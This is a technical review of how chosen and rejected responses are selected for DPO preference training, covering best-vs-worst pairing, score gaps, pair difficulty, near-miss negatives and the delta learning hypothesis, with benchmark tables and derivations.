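They tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and sampling eight responses per prompt. BoNBoN reached high win rates with little change in response length. DPO and a related method reached similar win rates only with responses almost twice as long as the original model's. Training on the best and worst responses also worked much better than training on the pairs that came with the datasets.

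The same reward model ranked the responses and scored the final policies, so every label was correct by the standard of this test, and more accurate labels cannot explain the results. But the original pairs came from other models, so on-policy sampling could explain some of the advantage over those pairs. Gui and colleagues only tried pairing the best response with the worst.

A later comparison was less favourable. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) used several methods and settings to train a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. They looked for the runs with the best trade-offs, where no other run achieved a higher reward or win rate without moving further from the original model. BoNBoN accounted for 4% of these runs in one comparison and 7% in the other, DPO for 42% and 10%, and their own method for half in each. They trained DPO on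 comparisons among six reviews per prompt instead of only the best and worst.

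## The case for a rejected response that is poor but not the worst

Xiao and colleagues concluded that the rejected response should be poor, but not the lowest-scored one available. They raised the number of responses sampled per prompt from 5 to 200 and used DPO to train policies on best-vs-worst pairs. Performance stopped improving and often declined, even though sampling more responses widens the score gap, which should improve the pairs if wider gaps make labels more reliable.

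### The experiment

They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, which they first trained with SFT on a public set of chat dialogues. The other two were instruction-tuned models from the same families. Each model answered the UltraFeedback prompts at a temperature of 0.8, and ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the responses. They then trained the models with DPO for one pass over the pairs.

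To compare other pairing rules, the researchers sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores. For each prompt, they kept seven responses: the highest-scored, the lowest-scored, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets, each with one kind of pair. They trained each of the four models on every dataset, producing 84 policies.

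### The length-controlled win rate

The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. For each of the benchmark's 805 instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's and gives the probability that the tested model's is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The raw win rate depends heavily on length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, and its win rate against its own normal answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

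$$P(\text{model } m \text{ wins}) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, measures how good the model is compared with the baseline $b$. The middle term is the effect of length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The tanh function levels off, so very long answers gain little over long ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. If a model wins half its comparisons only because length adds 0.4 inside the brackets, its corrected win rate is $\mathrm{logistic}(-0.4)$, or about 40%.

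With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions to be brief or detailed. The correlation with model rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the regression can only estimate the effect of length if a model gives both long and short answers, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether it does. The correction also does not remove the judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists.

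### What happened with more samples

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the results of best-vs-worst pairing were as follows.

| Responses per prompt | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 23.8 |
| 2 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 45.2 |
| 20 | 46.9 |
| 60 | 43.0 |
| 200 | 43.1 |
| 400 | 42.0 |

Most of the benefit came from the first five responses, and the win rate fell beyond 20. The Llama base model's results fluctuated without a clear gain, the Mistral base model did not benefit either, and Mistral 7B Instruct improved slightly before declining.

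Of the 21 kinds of pair, the response at $\mu+2\sigma$ against the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ was usually the best. It gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a win rate of 48.18%. Xiao and colleagues report an advantage of about 3 points over the conventional method, by which they mean pairing the best and worst of five responses. The advantage over pairing the best and worst of the same 200 responses was 5 points. Pairs with small gaps did much worse. Pairing the responses at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu+\sigma$ gave a win rate of only 34.63%, although that is still well above the untrained model.

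The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 400 responses per prompt. The table shows the length-controlled win rates, in percent, for two ways of selecting the chosen response.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
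| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

Xiao and colleagues found that when the highest-scored response was chosen, rejecting an average response worked almost as well as rejecting one at $\mu-2\sigma$. Performance dropped when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one or was the very worst. They call the position $\mu-2\sigma$ crucial, which is a stronger claim than their table supports.

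They also tried rejecting responses at $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$, with 200 samples, and got 44.1% and 43.6%, close to the 43.1% for the lowest-scored response. These two results add little information because the response closest to $\mu-3\sigma$ or $\mu-4\sigma$ is often the lowest-scored one. The lowest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.75 standard deviations below the mean.

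The quality of the chosen response mattered too. With the rejected response fixed at $\mu-2\sigma$, win rates rose with the chosen response's score, up to about $\mu+2\sigma$. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also emphasises the chosen response.

### Rejecting the worst of five

Finding the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ requires a good estimate of each prompt's score distribution. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a simpler rule, in which the chosen response is the best of all N and the rejected response is the worst of five drawn at random. At N = 5, this is the usual best-vs-worst pairing. As N grows, the chosen response keeps improving while the rejected one stays about as poor.

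They describe the worst of five as an effective stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but on a normal distribution the two are not very close. The lowest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, nearer to $\mu-\sigma$. Only 2.3% of responses score below $\mu-2\sigma$, so the chance that the worst of five does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^5 \approx 0.11$$

The lowest of about 27 draws would average $\mu-2\sigma$. Real scores are not exactly normal, and a long lower tail would change these figures somewhat.

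The rule can still work because the win rates for rejected responses between $\mu$ and $\mu-2\sigma$ were so similar. It also nearly always avoids the worst response, since the lowest-scored of 200 samples is among the random five only 2.5% of the time.

With this rule, all four models improved as N rose from 5 to 200, although Llama 3 8B Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200. Its results also improved and then levelled off when Skywork, another reward model, scored the responses. However, 200 samples take 40 times as much generation and scoring as five.

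### Why the worst responses might be harmful

Among six datasets that all used the highest-scored response as chosen, the best-vs-worst dataset had the lowest training loss, even though other datasets produced better policies. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model overfit to the best-vs-worst pairs.

The policy saw each pair only once, so this is not the usual overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. For the loss on new pairs to be so low, the policy must have applied something it learned from earlier pairs. The worst responses may share an obvious flaw, and the policy may have learned to avoid it without learning much about what separates a good response from a decent one. The DPO loss allows this because, according to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), it reaches its minimum when the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen one.

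Xiao and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. For large N, the highest and lowest scores are roughly $\mu \pm \sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the gap grows as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. They put this gap into the DPO loss and conclude that the loss flattens and the training signal fades. But the DPO loss does not include the scores, so a wide gap can weaken the signal only indirectly, if it makes the two responses easier for the policy to tell apart.

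The size of the score gap is also unlikely to explain the drop in performance. With 400 normally distributed scores, the best response is on average 5.9 standard deviations above the worst and about 5 above the response at $\mu-2\sigma$, which is roughly the ninth lowest. Yet the win rates for these two choices of rejected response differed by 7 points.

Such a large effect would make sense if the lowest-scoring responses were different in kind, for example cut off, repetitive or in the wrong language. They could also be reasonable responses that ArmoRM had misjudged. Xiao and colleagues did not examine what these responses contained, so neither possibility has direct support. Another possible reason is that the policy rarely writes anything like its worst response in 400, so learning to avoid it does little to improve its usual output.

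The training settings may also matter. Three of the models used a $\beta$ of 0.01, which holds the policy only loosely to the reference model, while LLM-jp-4 used a value 50 times larger. A larger $\beta$ may not be enough to prevent the decline, though, because the results for Mistral 7B Instruct, trained with a $\beta$ of 0.1, also fell eventually.

### Comparison with earlier results

Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% for their method with 400 samples, against 42.0% for best-vs-worst. The 49.1% appears to come from pairing the highest-scored response with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$, not from the worst-of-five rule, because it matches their result for that pairing.

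Others had already come close to this figure with five samples. In an update to their paper, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM as the scorer, and DPO on best-vs-worst pairs reached 48.2% with the same Llama model. *AlphaPO* (2025) gives 47.2% for DPO in the corresponding ArmoRM setting.

| DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct | Responses per prompt | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
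|---|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-worst, Meng and colleagues | 5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Best-vs-worst, *AlphaPO* | 5 | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| Best-vs-worst, Xiao and colleagues | 5 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
| Best-vs-worst, Xiao and colleagues | 400 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Best against $\mu-2\sigma$, Xiao and colleagues | 400 | 49.1 | 50.2 |

The three runs with five samples differ by 3 points, as much as the gain Xiao and colleagues report over their five-sample baseline. Each win rate also has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points because the set of test instructions is limited. The lead of 49.1% over 48.2% is therefore too small to mean much, especially since it took 80 times as many samples. Changing the training method made a larger difference. Meng and colleagues reached 53.7% with five samples using SimPO.

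The 7-point gap between the two rules at 400 samples is more convincing because both results come from the same team and the same pool of responses. It is good evidence against pairing the best response with the worst when many responses are sampled, but the case against doing so with five responses is much weaker.

All these results also depend on an LLM judge. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct, before any further training, has a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 45.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the judge can therefore affect the win rate as much as preference training does, although the ranking of two pairing rules might stay the same.

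A model's win rate can also rise while its performance on other tasks falls. Meng and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68.7% to 54.5% after DPO on the ArmoRM-scored pairs. Xiao and colleagues found no such loss with their rule. Their Llama model scored 75.1% before training and 77.3% after it, using 200 samples.

### Pairs that are too hard to learn from

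The poor results for small gaps fit with other work on the difficulty of preference pairs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by how badly a trained model predicts a pair it has not seen. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and calculated its loss on each pair in the other half, then repeated this with different splits and averaged each pair's losses. Models from different families learned the pairs in a similar order, which suggests that difficulty is partly a property of the pair.

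Removing the hardest pairs helped all four models tested. Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, rather than the full data, raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral 7B model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. However, the method tends to favour longer responses.

Hard pairs might have wrong labels. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. It is therefore unlikely that most of the labels were wrong, but they could still have been close to random, because reversing a set of labels that is half wrong leaves half of them wrong. Reversing only the labels that ArmoRM identified improved win rates by less than a point.

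They instead argue that hard pairs are too difficult for a model to learn. In a test with three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A fixed difficulty threshold would therefore suit some models better than others.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite. It favours pairs with a small gap between a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards, $\beta h_\theta$ in the earlier notation, because the model still ranks these pairs with little confidence and can learn more from them. Gao and colleagues' loss is low when this gap is large, so their method would tend to keep the pairs that this one discards.

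Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, offer a compromise. They drew 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three levels of score gap and trained Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. Results worsened as the gap narrowed. They suggest that when two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with wider gaps, then SFT to the chosen responses from pairs with a gap below 0.5, ignoring the rejected ones. The policy can then still learn from close pairs without having to learn a doubtful distinction.

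The evidence for training in order of difficulty is mixed. Pang and colleagues found that going from easy pairs to hard ones worked better than a random order. Gao and colleagues got similar results from easy pairs whether they sorted or shuffled them, so most of their gain came from leaving out the hard ones.

Prompts can also be too hard. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, ranked the UltraFeedback prompts by the average score of ten responses and made best-vs-worst pairs from five. For an SFT model based on Llama 3.1 8B, training on the hardest quarter of prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.2%, compared with an average of 29.5% for equal numbers of easier prompts. Training on only the easiest 30% helped, but ordering the prompts from easy to hard did not, nor did improving the chosen responses for the hard prompts. For the stronger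 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, hard and easier prompts worked about equally well, at 34.3% and 34.8%, which again suggests that difficulty depends on the model.

### Near misses in reasoning tasks

Close pairs are risky partly because a scorer may get their order wrong. In mathematics, developers can often check the final answer, so they can be confident in the label even when the two solutions look almost the same. A plausible solution with a wrong answer could then teach the policy more than an obvious failure.

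In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested this idea on multiple-choice science questions. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then picked the option with the highest ratio of the first model's probability to the second's. Training on correct answers alone gave 66% accuracy. Adding the second model raised this to 81% when the wrong answers were other options for the same question. Wrong answers taken from other questions helped less, and unrelated text helped least, though accuracy still reached about 70%. The method cannot easily generate text, so these results may not carry over to DPO.

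Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested near misses with DPO in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write convincing wrong solutions. Its reward was highest when the final answer was wrong but the format was correct and a reward model and an LLM judge rated the reasoning highly. They then paired these solutions with correct ones from the policy, which was already trained with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also made pairs with ordinary sampled wrong solutions. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

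| Policy | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong solutions | Plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.4 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 24.0 | 24.8 |

Training on plausible errors gave the better result each time, but it improved on the starting policy by at most 0.6 points. The difference was clearest for the smallest model, which lost almost 4 points after training on ordinary errors. The two kinds of rejected solution also came from different models, so plausibility may not be the only cause of the difference.

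Di and colleagues examined the rejected solutions and found that ordinary wrong ones mostly had faulty logic and tended to get low scores from the reward model. Plausible wrong solutions more often applied a false fact or theorem within otherwise coherent reasoning, and their scores were close to those of correct solutions. In one example, a wrong solution scored 3.34 and a correct one 3.21. Best-vs-worst pairing with this reward model could have marked the wrong solution as chosen, so developers who want to use near misses need to check answers separately.

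Results from medicine are harder to interpret. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained three models with DPO to answer medical exam questions, using a randomly drawn wrong option as the rejected response. DPO gave lower accuracy than SFT for Phi-3-mini (60% against 68%) and Qwen 2.5 7B (63% against 77.5%), but higher accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B (64% against 57%), which was the weakest before training. They attribute the two lower scores to wrong answers that were too arbitrary to be informative. However, they did not test DPO with more carefully chosen errors, and each DPO result comes from a single run. Their random errors were also other options for the same question, which Hamdan and Yuret count as near misses.

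## Whether the better response or the gap does the teaching

Most of the experiments so far varied which response to reject, which leaves open what a policy learns from a pair. It might mainly learn to write like the chosen response, in which case developers should look for better chosen responses. But if it learns from the difference between the two, a mediocre chosen response could be enough, as long as the rejected one is clearly worse.

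Pan, Cai and colleagues argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the gap in quality between the two responses can be enough to teach the policy, even when the policy already writes better responses than either of them. Both teams ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the choice of policy cannot explain the disagreement.

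### The policy that minimises the DPO loss

Pan and colleagues worked out which policy DPO would reach if training minimised the loss completely. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the probability that $y$ appears as the chosen response to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. The result is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

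where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected become more likely, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the change larger.

The formula assumes that, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws. Take two responses $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected then occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with the opposite order in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the policy's implied probability that $a$ beats $b$ equals the share of these pairs in which $a$ is the chosen response:

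$$\sigma\big(\beta[h(a)-h(b)]\big) = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

Solving for the difference gives

$$\beta\,[h(a)-h(b)] = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Since $h$ is the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, this is the formula above. The formula holds even if preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

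The independence assumption holds when two models answer each prompt separately and one of them always supplies the chosen response. It fails for best-vs-worst pairs because the chosen response always has the higher score. If the scorer is consistent, $b$ never beats $a$, and the loss keeps falling as the difference in $h$ grows without limit. For these pairs, the formula gives the direction of training but not its endpoint.

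Pan and colleagues point out that when $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the policy becomes $\pi_w$. They consider it unreasonable to expect responses much better than the chosen ones. They also argue that the rejected responses often matter little. Suppose two sets of rejected responses differ only in texts that almost never appear as chosen. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is close to zero for those texts with either set, so the two sets lead to similar policies.

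### Changing one side of the pair

To test this, Pan and colleagues collected five responses from several models to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a Skywork reward model. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with standard DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.1, changing either the chosen or the rejected response. The table's last column averages four other benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

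| Chosen | Rejected | Average score gap | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Fourth | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Third | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | Second | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Second | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Third | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
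| Fourth | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

When the rejected response was always the worst, choosing the best response instead of the fourth-best raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Rejecting the worst response instead of the second-best, with the best always chosen, raised it by only 2.9 points, even though the rejected response's score changed by more than the chosen response's had in the first comparison. Pairing the best response with the second-best also worked far better than pairing the fourth-best with the worst, despite the narrower gap, which is the opposite of what we would expect if only the gap mattered.

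The contrast is smaller on the other benchmarks. Improving the chosen response raised their average by 2.9 points, and worsening the rejected one raised it by 2.2. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the corresponding gains were 2.4 and 0.3 points. The chosen response therefore seems to matter more overall, but on UltraFeedback much of its advantage is specific to AlpacaEval 2.

Another experiment kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the gap. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In a different dataset, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points.

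Pan and colleagues also compared DPO with plain imitation (SFT). They kept the best responses as chosen and generated new rejected responses from the current policy throughout training. In theory, this should be close to SFT. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so pushing down random samples of its own output has no effect on average, to a first approximation. That leaves a push towards the chosen responses and a pull back towards the reference model. The win rates were 37.6% for this form of DPO and 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses.

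SFT alone therefore nearly tripled the win rate, from 12.7%. The chosen responses must have been much better than the policy's own, so this setting favoured imitation. The experiment cannot show what happens when copying the chosen responses would not improve the policy.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that, for some natural preference pairs, SFT on the chosen response does not help the model, or even harms it, while preference training on the same pair makes the model's own responses better than the chosen one.

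One experiment used UltraFeedback after removing every response written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an average of 63.9 over eight benchmarks. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered that to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs, used instead of SFT, raised it to 64.5. The 3B model started at 57.8 and fell to 54.0 with SFT but rose to 59.0 with DPO.

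The next experiment replaced quality with the number of bold section headings, which is easy to count. When asked to include bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9. Geng and colleagues trained copies of the model on 16,384 prompts, using responses with exactly two or three bold sections.

| Training | Average number of sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with three sections | 4.4 |
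| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three sections against three | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards three sections, as expected. DPO taught it that more sections are better, and it ended up putting nearly every word in bold. A policy can therefore go far beyond its chosen responses, sometimes to an absurd degree, and DPO can exaggerate unintended differences in style in the same way.

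In a test of ordinary response quality, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The chosen responses were therefore no better than what the model already wrote. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. From the same starting point, it fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels and to 62.7 after SFT on the model's own responses. The ordering fits the hypothesis, but a gain of 0.4 points is small.

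### Replacing the judge with model size

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the full training recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had generated responses to about 271,000 prompts with strong models, including some with more than 70 billion parameters, and scored the responses with GPT-4o. They used the highest-scored response to each prompt as the chosen one and a lower-scored response as the rejected one. Geng and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's annotations cost about $10,000.

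Their replacement labels responses by model size instead of using a judge. One small model writes every chosen response, and the next smaller model in the same family writes every rejected one. With a 3-billion-parameter model writing the chosen responses, generating the data takes about 6% of the original computation. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on three such datasets. Before this training, it averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks.

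| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's own average | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. The difference of 0.4 points is too small to show that the cheap dataset is better, particularly since Geng and colleagues selected the best of several settings and random seeds, as the Tülu developers also did.

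The averages hide the fact that in mathematics, however, the policy was learning from a better model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1, while the policy scored 31.2 before training and 42.6 after. Other results are cleaner because the policy already outscored the model whose responses it trained on. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the policy's initial 76.0, yet training on its responses raised the policy to 81.5. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 64.0 on IFEval, and the policy rose from 71.3 to 78.6.

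Model size was a reasonable substitute for GPT-4o's labels. The two agreed on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9. But agreement with a judge does not guarantee correct answers. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size labels with reference answers. Only about a fifth of the pairs could be ordered this way, since both responses were wrong in most of the others. Within that fifth, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs on tasks for AI agents, but only about 66% on reasoning tasks.

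#### How large the gap has to be

To separate the effects of gap and quality, Geng and colleagues took seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained a policy on responses from every combination of a larger and a smaller model. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. The policies improved as the average gap in ratings widened to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve.

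The quality of the chosen responses also had a threshold. When they came from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the policy, the gains were smaller than the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Once the model writing the chosen responses was about as good as the policy, using a stronger one added little. SFT results, however, kept improving with the strength of the model that wrote the responses. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave larger gains than SFT on responses from the 72B model.

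Two combinations, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse than it was before training. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because the policy learns to avoid good behaviour. They leave open which properties of a gap matter besides its size.

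### Why the gap between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Each input $x$ is a random vector with $d$ independent normal coordinates. Its true label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1. A student classifies inputs by the same rule, with parameters $\theta_0$ in place of $\theta^*$, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

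Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label each input. Training raises the student's log-probability of the label $y_c$ from the better teacher and lowers that of the label $y_r$ from the worse one. For one input, the step is proportional to $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. It is zero when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

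$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher make with $\theta^*$. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are worse than the student.

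The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. It does harm if it reinforces errors the student already makes. Training helps at first if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's normalised parameters and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the right-hand side is usually small. For a student with an accuracy of 80% and teachers with 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of random teacher pairs to help. The student must also stop in time, before it picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

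The theorem shows that the student improves, but the gain can be tiny. In the same example, if the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the student improves from 80% to only about 80.2%, even at the best stopping point. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction, they largely cancel in $v$, and the student can reach about 87%. Pairing two models from one family may therefore help, since they probably share many errors. But real language models may also share errors with the policy, which the proof treats as unlikely.

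### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI adopted delta learning for its next open models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). The SFT stage for the reasoning models already used more than two million examples, with reasoning traces from strong models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Further SFT on traces from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but training with DPO on pairs of those same traces and much worse ones improved it.

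In the preference data for the 7B reasoning model, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen traces and Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones. The table compares scores before and after DPO for this model and its 32B version.

| Benchmark | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 88.3 |
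| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 90.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 86.5 |

DPO improved reasoning, programming and conversation but slightly reduced instruction-following. Later reinforcement learning more than reversed that decline. The developers found that reinforcement learning worked better after DPO than directly after SFT.

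These results count against the idea that good chosen responses are enough by themselves, because the same traces hurt the policy when it trained on them alone and helped when they were paired with worse responses. The results do not show that weak chosen responses are enough, since Qwen3 32B was stronger than the 7B policy on every benchmark in the table.

The developers combined methods for the version without long reasoning traces. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, list its preference data as 125,000 pairs with a Qwen3 32B response preferred over a Qwen3 0.6B response, another 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

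The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the reasoning data to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Ordinary DPO on these pairs left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The developers traced the problem to a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the sub-networks. During DPO, the most important sub-network changed for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on, and for 5% with it off. With it off, DPO improved the quality of responses without harming reasoning.

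### When one pair of models is not enough

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much poorer results from size labels. They took the preference prompts for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Allen Institute model, and generated new responses with two models from the same family, one larger and one smaller. The original data, which had responses from many models judged by an LLM, raised OLMo 2 1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The datasets built from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other small models also gained less from a single pair than from the original data.

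They argue that a fixed pair of models makes the label too easy to guess. Any habit that one model has and the other lacks, such as a formatting style, helps predict which response is chosen, regardless of quality. In their experiments, the policies ordered data from a single pair of models correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original data, but improved less on benchmarks.

The average improved for three of the four policies when the responses came from nine models and were labeled by the models' benchmark scores rather than their size. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. All four policies still did much worse than when trained on the original data, which also had the advantage of a judge.

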